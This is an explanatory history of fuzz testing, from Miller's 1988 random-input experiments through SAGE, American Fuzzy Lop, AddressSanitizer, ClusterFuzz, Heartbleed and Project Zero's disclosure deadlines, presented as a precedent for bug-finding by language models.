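# Fuzzing and dynamic analysis as a precedent for bug-finding by language models

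## What fuzzing is, and the first experiments, 1988 to 2006

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds mistakes in software by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs, many of them nonsense, and recording which ones make it crash or stop responding. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, named the method in 1988. Fuzzing has since found tens of thousands of bugs in web browsers, operating systems and libraries that other programs depend on. Language models now find bugs in the same code, including code that fuzzers had tested for years, and both their developers and their critics cite fuzzing as the precedent for what comes next.

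### Bugs, vulnerabilities and memory

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its authors did not intend. Suppose a small program, written in the language C, reads a visitor's name. The programmer sets aside eight bytes of memory for it (programmers call such a space a buffer) and copies the name in, one character at a time, until the visitor presses Enter:

```c
char name[8];
int c, i = 0;

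while ((c = getchar()) != '\n')
    name[i++] = c;
```

"Ada" fits. "Bartholomew" has eleven letters, so the first eight fill the buffer and the other three go into whatever memory comes next, because C does not check the position against the size of the buffer unless the programmer writes that check. If nothing else uses those three bytes, the program carries on normally. If they held a number, it carries on with a wrong number. If the name runs to many thousands of letters, the copying reaches memory that the operating system never gave to the program, and the operating system stops the program, which is a crash. The loop has a second mistake, which is that it never stops copying if the input ends without an Enter.

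A memory-safety error is a read or write of memory that the program should not touch. Examples include following a pointer (a stored memory address) that points nowhere and handing the same piece of memory back to the system twice. Such errors are common in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. The bug in the name-reading loop is only a nuisance if the person at the keyboard types all the names, but it is a vulnerability if names arrive over the internet, because a stranger can then choose what the program writes into memory it should not change. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies each flaw in a shared catalogue so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2019-18634, for instance, is a buffer overflow in sudo,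 the Unix command that runs other programs with an administrator's rights. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

A tool could catch the faulty loop without running the program, by examining the code and detecting that nothing limits `i`. This is called static analysis. It can cover code that no test reaches, but it raises false alarms, or false positives. If another part of the program has already cut every name to seven characters, the loop is harmless, and a person has to spend time finding that out. The tools also miss real bugs. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, judged that even the best of them had had little success with out-of-bounds errors like Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

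Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis, which examines a program while it runs. When a fuzzer reports a crash, the program has actually crashed, and the fuzzer has saved the input that caused it so that anyone can try it again. However, a run gives evidence only about the code it executed.

### Inputs, harness, oracle

Every fuzzing system needs a source of inputs, a harness that delivers them to the code under test, and an oracle that decides whether a run has gone wrong.

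The easiest way to generate test inputs is at random, but most programs check their input before doing much with it. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a University of Wisconsin-Madison course chapter, illustrates this with database queries. A stream of random bytes almost never begins with a valid command, so the database rejects it and the test never reaches the code that searches tables. A generator that draws each byte at random produces the six letters of `select` on average once in 256⁶ tries, or about 280 trillion, which would take almost nine thousand years at a thousand tries a second. Testers avoid this problem by altering valid inputs or by generating inputs from a description of the format, but somebody has to supply the examples or the description.

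The harness can be as simple as an ordinary pipe for a Unix command that reads text. A text editor needs a harness that imitates a terminal, a program with windows and buttons needs one that fakes mouse clicks, and a server needs one that connects to it over the network. A function inside a library needs a small program that calls it. Whatever the harness does not call goes untested, and a harness that calls the code in a way no real program would can produce crashes that do not matter. Random input can also make a program disrupt the test. The process monitor `top`, which can terminate other programs, killed Miller and colleagues' fuzzing tools and sometimes the tester's login session.

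Classic fuzzing uses a very simple oracle, under which a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise. Nobody has to work out the correct output, so one tool can test hundreds of unrelated programs, but many bugs go undetected. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter gives the example of a Java compiler that responds to a program by printing the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which would count as a pass. The name-reading program would also pass if it overwrote three unused bytes without crashing, at least until compilers gained the extra checks known as sanitizers. Hangs are hard to identify because, from outside, an endless loop looks just like a very slow calculation or a program waiting for someone to type.

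### A thunderstorm and a class project

Programmers were feeding junk input to programs before 1988. Douglas McIlroy, a member of the Bell Labs group that made Unix, recalled in a mailing-list exchange with McVoy (2022) that Dennis Ritchie had once given a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many crashed, which McIlroy wrote surprised nobody, and the bugs went unfixed. In 1983, Apple developers used a tool called The Monkey, which sent random mouse and keyboard events to Macintosh programs, to find bugs that appeared only when memory ran short.

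Miller got the idea for fuzzing on a stormy night in the autumn of 1988. He was logged in to the university's computers from home, over a telephone line and a modem with no error correction, and the storm kept inserting stray characters into what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed programs on those computers, including editors and other tools that people relied on every day. He was teaching the graduate course on operating systems that term, and he added the puzzle to its list of projects. Three teams tried it, and only the team of Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded.

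They wrote a generator of random characters called `fuzz`, a program called `ptyjig` that imitated a terminal, and scripts to run the tests unattended. They used twelve kinds of input, which were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bytes long, with or without unprintable characters, and with or without the zero byte. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) reported on 88 utilities and seven versions of Unix, though they had so far tested only one program on one of the versions. On the other six, the share of utilities that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5 percent (12 of 49, on IBM's AIX) to 33.3 percent (25 of 75, on a Hewlett-Packard system). The utilities that failed included `vi` and `emacs`, the most popular text editors of the time.

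AIX was a commercially tested product, but a quarter of its utilities still failed. Miller and colleagues inferred that random input finds errors that ordinary testing misses. That seems right, although AIX also had the lowest failure rate of the six systems.

The pair then traced the crashes back to the source code wherever they could get it. The most common mistake, as in the invented example above, was a loop that copied input into an array without checking the array's size. Calls to `gets` caused a similar problem, because this standard C function reads a line into a buffer but has no parameter for the buffer's size. The debugger `adb` hung when its input stopped in the middle of a line. The equation formatter `eqn` assumed that every character had a code below 128, so it treated higher codes as negative numbers and looked outside its own table. `units`, which converts measurements, caught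 and counted arithmetic errors but then returned to the instruction that had failed, so it looped forever.

An unusual failure occurred in `csh`, a command shell. It put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to a printing function that treats percent signs as formatting instructions. The shell crashed when random input contained such an instruction. The testers then wrote a variant by hand that specified a field 888,888,888 characters wide, which made most versions of `csh` print blanks endlessly. Every other failure in the study came from the automatic tests.

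That same autumn, the Internet worm, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, brought much of the internet to a standstill. It broke into some machines through a call to `gets`. Miller and colleagues had crashed the `ftp` and `telnet` programs through the same function, and they noted the connection. But they were studying reliability, and they listed the search for security holes as future work, an idea they credited to an anonymous referee.

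### "Inefficient and ad hoc"

The first journal to receive the paper rejected it, with reviews that the University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter calls brutal. One reviewer suggested, in ruder words, that Miller consider leaving computer science. The reviewers complained that the work had too little formal prose and too few equations to count as research on testing. *Communications of the ACM* found other reviewers and published it in December 1990. IFIP Working Group 10.4 later credited the paper with launching a field, in *Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2022).

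The hostility to random testing predated Miller's work. Glenford Myers's standard 1979 textbook had called randomly generated tests "at best, an inefficient and ad hoc approach to testing". The accepted method was to divide the possible inputs into classes, choose cases from each, and compare the output with a specification. In a 1984 paper, Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos found that random selection compared well with this systematic method and often took less effort, but they drew their inputs from a set of meaningful test cases, whereas Miller's students used random characters.

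The critics were right that a random test gives no assurance about how much of a program it has exercised, and that a clean result proves very little. Miller and colleagues conceded in print that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program, and they offered the method as a low-effort addition to formal testing. But the critics were wrong to suppose that a method with no guarantees would find nothing useful.

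The more practical objection from software companies was that no real user types such things. Miller later admitted that he had no good answer at first, but attackers gave him one because they will type any input that works.

### The later rounds

Miller gave new students the same kind of project every few years. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) describes the 1995 round, which covered nine Unix platforms. The three commercial systems that could be compared with 1990 had all improved. Hewlett-Packard's improved the most, with its failure rate falling from 33 percent to 18 percent. But the seven commercial systems still had an average failure rate of 23 percent. About 40 percent of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there, unchanged, although the students had published the file names and line numbers of the faulty code and people had downloaded the material more than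 2,000 times.

Free software did much better. Of the utilities that came with Linux, 9 percent failed, as did 6 percent of those from the GNU project, whose volunteers had no formal testing department. Miller and colleagues offered several explanations, including that bug reports reach a named person and that users can read and repair the code themselves. They also acknowledged that a company has to support far more versions and machines than volunteers do.

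The 1995 students also replaced the library function that gives programs memory with a version that sometimes reported that none was left. Of the 53 programs they tried with it, 25 crashed because they never checked for that result. The students tested programs with windows and menus too, as did the later studies. In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications*, Forrester and Miller (2000) sent 33 applications random but valid key presses and mouse clicks, and 15 of them crashed or hung. Nearly all failed when sent random internal Windows messages. Some of those messages carry memory addresses, which the applications evidently used without checking, and any program running on the machine could send one to any other. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) found that 7 percent of command-line tools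 and 73 percent of graphical programs failed on Apple's system.

| Year | Programs tested | Input | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line utilities, six Unix systems | Random characters | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Utilities, seven commercial Unix systems | Random characters | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Utilities, Linux and GNU | Random characters | 9% and 6% |
| 1995 | 38 graphical Unix programs | Mixed, partly invalid | 58% |
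| 1995 | The same 38 | Legal events only | 26% |
| 2000 | 33 Windows NT applications | Legal keyboard and mouse events | 45% |
| 2006 | 135 Mac OS X command-line tools | Random characters | 7% |
| 2006 | 30 Mac OS X graphical programs | Legal keyboard and mouse events | 73% |
| 2020 | 74 Linux, 76 macOS and 78 FreeBSD utilities | Random characters, up to 100 MB | 12%, 16% and 19% |

The share of graphical programs that failed on legal events alone rose from 26 percent to 45 and then to 73. In InternetNews' *Fuzzing at 18*, Miller gave an economic explanation. Customers pay for new features and expect repairs for free, so companies make software only as reliable as the market demands. He may be right, but each round tested a different operating system and nobody retested the earlier ones, so the figures cannot separate the effect of time from the change of platform. The University of Wisconsin-Madison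 chapter leaves that question open.

### The repeat of 2020

By 2020 fuzzing was routine at large software companies, and much more sophisticated fuzzers existed, including ones that use feedback on which code each input has reached. Miller and colleagues tested the standard utilities again with their old method, which uses no such feedback, to see whether it still found failures. On Linux 9 of 74 utilities failed (12 percent), on macOS 12 of 76 (16 percent) and on FreeBSD 15 of 78 (19 percent). The earlier rates were 9 percent for Linux in 1995 and 7 percent for the Mac in 2006, so reliability appears to have declined. The researchers concluded that it had at least not improved.

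The comparison makes the earlier results look slightly better than they should, because no earlier round used inputs above 100 kilobytes, while the 2020 round used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes. Three of the nine Linux failures in 2020 required inputs above the old limit. Without them, the failure rate is 6 of 74, or 8 percent, which is where Linux stood 25 years earlier. With the same correction, the Mac failure rate still rose, to 11 or 12 percent, though the selection of tools was different.

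Programmers had learned to avoid several specific errors, but they still did not reliably check buffer sizes. Failures from `gets` and similar functions had disappeared, along with those from negative character codes and division by zero. Miller and colleagues also count mishandled end-of-input as extinct, but they describe how `bison`, a tool for building compilers, waits forever for a line ending after its input has run out. In `ctags`, which indexes source code, one loop lacked a buffer check that another loop a few lines further down had; the faulty loop apparently dated from 1994. Several other bugs were more than twenty years old, and a few minutes of random input at any time since their introduction could have exposed them. Programmers also kept introducing new bugs, the most recent in 2019. The developers of these utilities had a free test, a published method and three decades of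 results, but most of them seem never to have made fuzzing part of preparing a release.

Rewriting utilities in Rust, which checks array bounds automatically, helped with some of these problems. Three of the 14 Rust utilities failed, compared with one of the standard versions, but all three hung rather than crashed. At least two of these were slow rather than stuck. The Rust version of `ptx`, an indexing tool, would have taken an estimated 155 hours to process its 93-megabyte line of junk.

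### Malformed messages at Oulu

In 1995, Miller and colleagues reported that random bytes had failed to crash any of the network services they tested. They took this as a good sign for the network's safety, but the result may have had as much to do with the test, because a server expects requests in a precise format and rejects most random bytes at the first check. There were already signs of this problem in the tests of graphical programs, where random input got deeper into the programs and found more bugs the more closely it followed the window system's rules.

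Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland built a method on that observation. Their PROTOS project, which began in 1999, hardly relied on chance. They wrote down the grammar of a network protocol, used it to produce a correct message, and then corrupted the message in a chosen place. A length field might specify far more data than followed, or a name might run to thousands of characters. Because the rest of the message was valid, it got past the early checks and reached the code that handled the corrupted field. They did this field by field and saved the resulting messages as a fixed suite that anyone could run against any manufacturer's product. The oracle was still crude. After a malformed message, the tester could send a correct one and see whether the device still responded.

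The best-known Oulu test suite was for SNMP, the protocol that administrators use to monitor routers, switches and printers. In February 2002 the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for security reports, published a warning based on the Oulu tests. The list of affected manufacturers was very long, and included companies that had made the same sorts of mistakes in code they had written separately.

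A failure in such a suite is also easier to diagnose than one caused by 100,000 random characters, because the tester knows which field was wrong. But someone had to write the grammar by hand for every protocol, and the suite contained only the kinds of damage its writers had thought of.

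## Guided search and memory-error detectors, 2006 to 2015

The Oulu researchers got malformed messages past a program's early checks by writing out each format by hand. Between 2006 and 2015, other researchers automated much of that work by observing what a program did with one input and using the result to choose the next. In the same years, compiler engineers built detectors for memory errors that cause no crash, so fuzzers could report bugs they had previously triggered unnoticed.

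### SAGE solves for the next input

Windows includes parsers (code that reads and interprets a file) for hundreds of file formats, and a vulnerability in any one of them could require Microsoft to send an expensive patch to more than a billion PCs. The usual test was black-box fuzzing, which alters valid files at random without using information about the program's internals.

Black-box fuzzing does badly when a bug depends on one particular value. Suppose a program adds 3 to a 32-bit number from its input and crashes if the result is 13. A random number triggers the crash once in about 4.3 billion tries, though anyone who reads the code can see that the input must be 10. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar use this example in *Billions and Billions of Constraints* to explain SAGE, a Microsoft tool that works out such values automatically.

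SAGE starts from a valid file and records every instruction that the program executes while reading it. It replays the recording with each byte of the file treated as an unknown, and collects the condition at every branch that depends on those unknowns. For example, if a branch checks whether x + 3 equals 13 and the input x was 0, the condition is x + 3 ≠ 13. SAGE reverses it to x + 3 = 13 and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns 10, which becomes the next test.

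A real program has thousands of such branches. SAGE reverses them one at a time and keeps all the earlier conditions, so each new file follows the old path up to one branch and then takes the other side. SAGE runs the program on each new file while checking for errors, ranks the files by how many new instructions they reached, and starts again from the best. Symbolic execution means replaying a program with unknowns in place of values, and white-box fuzzing is fuzzing that uses it.

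The method is slow. In one replay, a large Office application executed about 1.5 billion instructions while it read a 47-kilobyte file. SAGE collected 25,958 conditions and found new files for 2,980 of them. For the rest, no file could satisfy both the reversed condition and the earlier ones. The whole job took 62 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per new test.

In April 2007 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a bug in the code that reads animated cursors. An outside researcher, Alex Sotirov, had reported the bug, which extensive black-box fuzzing and static analysis had missed. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008), in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, tried SAGE on the same parser, starting from an ordinary cursor file and with no description of the format. On one processor core, SAGE produced a file that triggered the bug after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests. The researchers already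 knew the parser contained a serious bug, so the result is less impressive than a discovery. SAGE also found more than 30 new bugs in Windows applications Microsoft had already shipped.

While Microsoft was developing Windows 7, about a third of the bugs that its file fuzzers caught came from SAGE, according to Bounimova and colleagues. Microsoft typically ran SAGE last, so static analysis and black-box fuzzing had missed these bugs. The figure comes from people who built the tool, and they give no absolute number. The comparison is also uneven, because SAGE's share excludes bugs that earlier tools had already found, and the black-box fuzzers might have found some of the bugs in that share if they had run for longer.

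Microsoft's product groups were free to ignore SAGE, so its developers had to persuade them to use it by finding bugs that mattered. By 2012 it was running on an average of 200 machines a day. By 2013 it had run for more than 500 machine-years in total, according to a later version of the paper by Bounimova and colleagues.

### American Fuzzy Lop keeps whatever does something new

SAGE stayed inside Microsoft. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which did no constraint solving, brought guided fuzzing to everyone else. Michał Zalewski, a security engineer at Google, released it in November 2013 and officially announced it the following August in *(kind of) new tool* (Zalewski, 2014).

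Tavis Ormandy had already used the idea in 2007, when he measured which parts of a program each sample file reached and chose the most useful files as starting points for ordinary fuzzing. Zalewski wrote a fuzzer called Bunny in the same year. It selected inputs much as AFL later would, but also tried to work out how individual bits of the input affected the program's internal state. Bunny needed some adjustment for almost every new target and did little better than brute force, so he gave it up. His recollections are in *Historical Notes*, part of the documentation for AFL++, AFL's community-maintained successor. He argues there that a tool ten times more likely to find a bug but a hundred times slower is worse overall.

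AFL therefore runs the program at close to its normal speed and collects only a little information. It keeps a queue of input files, which at first holds the samples that the tester supplied, and repeats five steps:

1. Choose a file from the queue and trim it as far as possible without changing the program's path.
2. Alter it, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers, deleting a block or splicing in part of another file.
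3. Run the program on the result.
4. Record the branches that the program took.
5. Add the altered file to the queue if any of them are new, and otherwise discard it. Files that cause crashes go into a separate folder.

AFL makes the record with a few instructions that it inserts at each branch point when the tester compiles the program. These instructions count jumps from one place in the code to the next. A run through A, B, C, D, E visits the same five places as a run through A, B, D, C, E, but the second run contains three jumps that the first does not. AFL also records roughly how often each jump occurred, in ranges such as 4 to 7 or 32 to 127. A loop that runs twice instead of once therefore counts as new, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

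All the counters fit into 64 kilobytes, which makes the comparison very fast. The small size also means that two jumps sometimes share a counter, so AFL can miss something new. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, also by Zalewski, reports a collision rate of 1.5 percent for a program with 2,000 branch points and 30 percent for one with 50,000.

### Four bytes, one at a time

A small example shows why saving partial successes matters so much. The following program crashes only if its input begins with the letters RIFF, as Windows animated cursor files and many sound files do:

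```c
if (in[0] == 'R')
    if (in[1] == 'I')
        if (in[2] == 'F')
            if (in[3] == 'F')
                abort();   /* crash */
```

Four bytes can hold 2³² different values, or about 4.3 billion. A blind fuzzer that tries a thousand random values a second would need about fifty days on average to match a specific one.

Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from `aaaa` and changes the first byte at random. It reaches `Raaa` after 256 tries on average. The program still does not crash, but it takes a branch it has not taken before, so the fuzzer saves the file. The fuzzer then changes the second byte of `Raaa` and reaches `RIaa` after about another 256 tries. All four bytes take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or one second. For a sequence of *n* bytes, guided guessing needs 256 × *n* tries on average, compared with 256ⁿ for blind guessing.

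This calculation underestimates the tries a guided fuzzer needs, because it assumes that the fuzzer always changes the right byte of the newest file. If it picks one of the four positions at random, each step takes 1,024 tries and the search takes 4,096. If it also picks at random from the files in its queue, the four steps take 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 tries, or 10,240 altogether, which is still only ten seconds. In a file of 10,000 bytes, however, a random change to a single byte has one chance in 2.56 million of putting the right value in the right place. In the manual for *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski advises testers to start with files under one kilobyte if they can.

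The calculation also understates how well blind fuzzing works. A tester who starts with valid sound files already has inputs that begin with RIFF, and changes elsewhere in those files always get past the check. AFL first works through a fixed series of small changes, so not all of its values are random.

The advantage disappears if the programmer compares all four bytes at once:

```c
if (memcmp(in, "RIFF", 4) == 0)
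    abort();   /* crash */
```

There is now only one branch. `RIFa` has three correct letters, but the program takes the same path as it does for `aaaa`, so the fuzzer discards it and each guess again has one chance in 2³² of being right. This assumes that AFL is not recording branches inside the comparison function. SAGE, by contrast, could solve this version in one step, because the condition specifies all four bytes.

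AFL's workaround is a dictionary, a list of words such as format names and programming keywords that it pastes into files. It can also compile a rough list itself by looking for runs of bytes where changing any one byte has the same effect on the program's path. The program is probably comparing the whole run with a fixed value. Checksums are harder to get past because a checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the file, so almost any change makes it wrong and the program rejects the file. Zalewski recommends removing the check from the copy of the program being tested.

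### What AFL found

Zalewski (2014), in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, described a case that works like the four-byte program. He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and used it to test a program that reads JPEG images, which begin with two fixed bytes. When AFL happened to get the first byte right, the program still rejected the file as not a JPEG, but it followed a slightly different path through the code, so AFL kept the file. It found the second byte soon afterwards. After about six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs, it had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Zalewski was surprised that it worked. He expected worse results with PNG images and non-trivial web pages, and thought that general-purpose tools able to solve such checks reliably were probably years away.

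He also measured how much each kind of feedback contributed, by fuzzing GNU `patch`, a utility that applies a list of edits to a file, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 different jumps in the code. Keeping files that reached new blocks of code raised the total to 1,130, keeping those that made new jumps raised it to 2,070, and also counting how often each jump was made raised it to 2,597. He tested only one program here, using his own fuzzer, and reaching code is easier than finding a bug in it. In a second experiment on `patch`, with the random alterations switched off, the full method found one crash and the others found none.

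The bugs in widely used software are better evidence. In November 2013, Zalewski reported flaws in two common JPEG libraries. One library failed to clear a table before using it, so an image could contain fragments of whatever that memory had held before. In a browser, this might expose private data to a web page. The flaw causes no crash, and the picture may look only slightly wrong.

Few people had heard of AFL until September 2014, when researchers disclosed Shellshock, a serious vulnerability in Bash, the standard command shell on most Linux systems. The first fix was incomplete. Within days, Zalewski used AFL to find two more severe vulnerabilities in Bash (Böck, 2015, *Fuzzing with american fuzzy lop*).

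In *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues argue that the tool succeeded because people could run it on many programs without knowing much about them, and because it found many vulnerabilities with little effort. That supports Zalewski's preference for speed and simplicity. He also doubted that symbolic execution could match brute force on complex software that people had already fuzzed well. The Windows 7 result is evidence against that view, although Microsoft had the specialists and machines needed to run SAGE.

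In April 2015, the developers of the LLVM compiler tools announced libFuzzer, which applies the same loop to software libraries. As LLVM (2015) explained, the tester writes a harness, often called a fuzz target, which is one function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. AFL normally starts a fresh copy of the program for every input, whereas libFuzzer calls the function repeatedly inside a single running program. This can be much faster, but LLVM warns that it is also more fragile. If one input changes memory that the library does not reset, the change can affect every later test, and a crash stops the fuzzer along with the library.

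### Valgrind and AddressSanitizer

Better inputs do not help if the program goes wrong and carries on, as the name-reading program could when "Bartholomew" overran its buffer.

Valgrind, a free tool from the early 2000s, detects many such errors without needing the program's source code. While the program runs, Valgrind translates its machine instructions and adds a check to each one that reads or writes memory. The checks read shadow memory, a separate area that records which bytes the program may use. Valgrind also detects when a program acts on memory it has never filled. But it misses overflows in most local variables, because a compiled program contains little information about where one variable ends and the next begins. It would probably have missed Bartholomew, since that buffer is a local variable.

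Valgrind is also slow. It found hundreds of significant bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, but it made the tests at least ten times slower, and Chromium (2011) reported that some of them timed out. It slows a standard set of benchmark programs by a factor of about twenty.

Google engineers released AddressSanitizer in May 2011 and described it in a paper the next year.

 

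The compiler adds the checks while it builds the program, when it still knows the position and size of every variable. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, give the details. Each group of eight bytes in the program's memory has one shadow byte. The value 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none. To find the shadow byte, the program divides the address by eight and adds a constant:

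shadow address = ⌊address / 8⌋ + offset

AddressSanitizer also surrounds each variable and each block of memory with guard zones, which the program must never touch. The eight bytes set aside for the name have the shadow value 0, and the guard zone after them has negative values. The first eight letters of "Bartholomew" pass the check. Before the program writes the ninth, the "m", the check finds a negative value, stops the program, and reports the faulty line.

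A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already freed, and guard zones do not catch it. Normally the system may soon give that memory to another part of the program, and the two parts then overwrite each other's data. AddressSanitizer marks the freed memory as forbidden and holds it in quarantine for a while before it can be reused, so that it can detect any access during that time.

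AddressSanitizer slowed the benchmarks by 73 percent on average and raised memory use to 3.4 times the original. A fuzzer could run more than ten times as many tests an hour with it as with Valgrind, though the two tools catch somewhat different errors. AddressSanitizer misses some bugs. A write far beyond its buffer can skip the guard zone and land in memory that is legitimately in use, and a use-after-free can go undetected if the program has since freed enough other memory to overflow the quarantine. The tool almost never raises false alarms, which matters when a machine produces the reports and a person has to read them.

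In its first ten months of use on Chromium, AddressSanitizer found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the browser and the libraries it relies on. They included 210 uses of freed memory, 73 overflows of memory allocated while the program ran, and 7 overflows of local variables. The typical bug therefore differed from the unchecked copying loops that Miller's students had found in 1990. Many reports came from Chromium's existing tests rather than from fuzzing, though Serebryany and colleagues do not say how many. Some of those tests had presumably been passing while the program misused its memory.

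Google engineers built related detectors for other kinds of error:

- ThreadSanitizer catches data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it.
- MemorySanitizer catches decisions based on memory that the program never filled, at a cost of 2.5 times the running time, according to Stepanov and Serebryany, in *MemorySanitizer*.
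- UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which other compiler developers also worked on, catches operations whose result the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store.

An early manual, LLVM's *LibFuzzer*, recommends building a library several times with different sanitizers and fuzzing each version. None of these sanitizers can check whether a program's answer is correct. Zalewski suggested that testers add their own checks, for example by making the program crash if two arithmetic libraries give different results, or if compressing and then decompressing a file changes it. Such checks catch wrong answers, but someone has to think of a rule that the program should obey.

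### Flash Player and ClusterFuzz

Google's fuzzing of Adobe's Flash Player, which Chrome included, shows what fuzzing could do in 2011 with a great deal of hardware. *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes how Google's engineers took 20 terabytes of Flash files from the company's web index. They spent a week on 2,000 processor cores finding a minimal set of files that together reached the same code as the whole collection. This technique, called corpus distillation, which Ormandy had tried in 2007, left about 20,000 files. The engineers then spent three more weeks on the same cores altering those files at random.

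The campaign produced about 400 distinct crash signatures, which Adobe initially sorted into 106 security bugs. More duplicates were found during the repairs, and the final update contained about 80 code changes. The campaign used roughly 150 years of processor time. On average, each code change took nearly two years of that time and accounted for about five crash signatures. Nobody checked how many of the crashes an attacker could have exploited. Adobe treated them all as exploitable, which avoided a lot of analysis but meant that its developers had to fix everything.

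Jurczyk and Coldwind later used a similar approach on Chrome's PDF reader and found more than 50 bugs over a few weeks. These campaigns ended, but programmers kept changing the code. In April 2012 Google announced ClusterFuzz, which fuzzed the security-critical parts of Chromium on a large group of machines. Outside researchers could contribute fuzzers and receive a reward if ClusterFuzz used them to find a vulnerability.

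Running fuzzers on many machines creates work that a single tester hardly notices, such as writing harnesses, recognising when a thousand crashes have the same cause, and getting the bugs fixed. ClusterFuzz automated part of this work. By December 2019 it was running on more than 25,000 cores with 2,500 fuzz targets and had found over 8,000 vulnerabilities, according to Black Hat's *ClusterFuzz* (2019).

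### Heartbleed

Adobe and Google could pay for testing, but much of the software they relied on came from small groups of volunteers. This became a public concern in April 2014, when a vulnerability named Heartbleed was disclosed in OpenSSL, the encryption library used by most web servers. The bug was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. If the message was a few bytes long but the stated length was 64 kilobytes, the server returned the message followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

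Heartbleed had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. It rarely caused a crash, because the program was reading its own memory, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have counted the run as a pass. AddressSanitizer could detect the error. In April 2015 Böck showed that AFL and AddressSanitizer together would have found it, although he knew where the bug was and could build his harness accordingly.

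Finding Heartbleed did not require guided search. False length fields were a standard kind of malformed input in the Oulu test suites. Codenomicon, a company founded by researchers from the Oulu project, discovered the bug while improving its own protocol-testing tools, at about the same time as Neel Mehta of Google. The methods for catching it already existed, but for two years either nobody applied them to this part of OpenSSL or anyone who did so did not report the bug.

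Heartbleed showed that very few people might examine an open-source library, even one essential to much of the internet. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations. Many programmers had believed that open-source software was safer because anyone could read it, and Miller and colleagues' 1995 results gave this view some support, since the free utilities failed much less often than the commercial ones. Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation had persuaded large technology companies to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects. Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, in July 2014, and in 2016 it began to fuzz open-source projects for free through a service called OSS-Fuzz.

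## Project Zero's campaigns against widely used software, 2014 to 2023

Project Zero grew out of part-time research by Google employees, which had contributed to the discovery of Heartbleed. Evans (2014) announced the full-time team and wrote that attackers were using zero-days against human rights activists and for industrial espionage. The team aimed to reduce the number of people harmed by targeted attacks, and it could examine any software that many people depend on.

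A single team cannot find every bug in that much software. One of the team's researchers described the practical aim as raising the bar (Jurczyk, 2016). If the team reports the easiest bugs to find, attackers must spend more to find each new one, and some can no longer afford it. Fuzzing suits this aim because attackers also fuzz and are likely to come across the same bugs.

### Ninety days to fix a bug

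Evans promised that the team would report each bug only to the software's developers, and that the public could read the report later, typically once a patch was available. The announcement set no deadline for getting fixes to users beyond "in a reasonable time", which in practice came to mean 90 days. If the developers have not released a fix by then, Project Zero publishes the details.

The team's researchers had reason to want a deadline. In 2013 Jurczyk and Coldwind complained in *Bochspwn* that Microsoft had left some of the Windows bugs they reported unfixed for nine months. During such a delay, an attacker may find the same bug, and users do not know they are exposed. But publishing an unfixed bug reveals it to every attacker before users have a patch.

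This argument became public in January 2015, when Google published a Windows vulnerability two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that customers might suffer as a result. The following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for developers who have a fix scheduled. Since 2021 the team has also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, to give users time to install the fix. In 2025 it began announcing new reports early, without the details.

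Project Zero's disclosure deadline may have made companies fix bugs faster. Project Zero reported 16 Windows font bugs in 2015 and early 2016, and Microsoft fixed each one within 60 to 84 days. Contestants had already used one of these bugs at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in March 2015, and Microsoft had known about it since then. Microsoft released the fix in August, almost five months after the contest but 82 days after Project Zero's report. That is what one would expect if Microsoft was working to the deadline, although it fixed several other font bugs in the same update and may have wanted to release them together.

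Project Zero restarted the 90-day deadline for one of the font bugs after Microsoft could not reproduce it. The bug appeared only with font smoothing switched off, as it was on the fuzzing machines, and the new 90 days began once both sides understood the problem.

### A thousand fixes to FFmpeg

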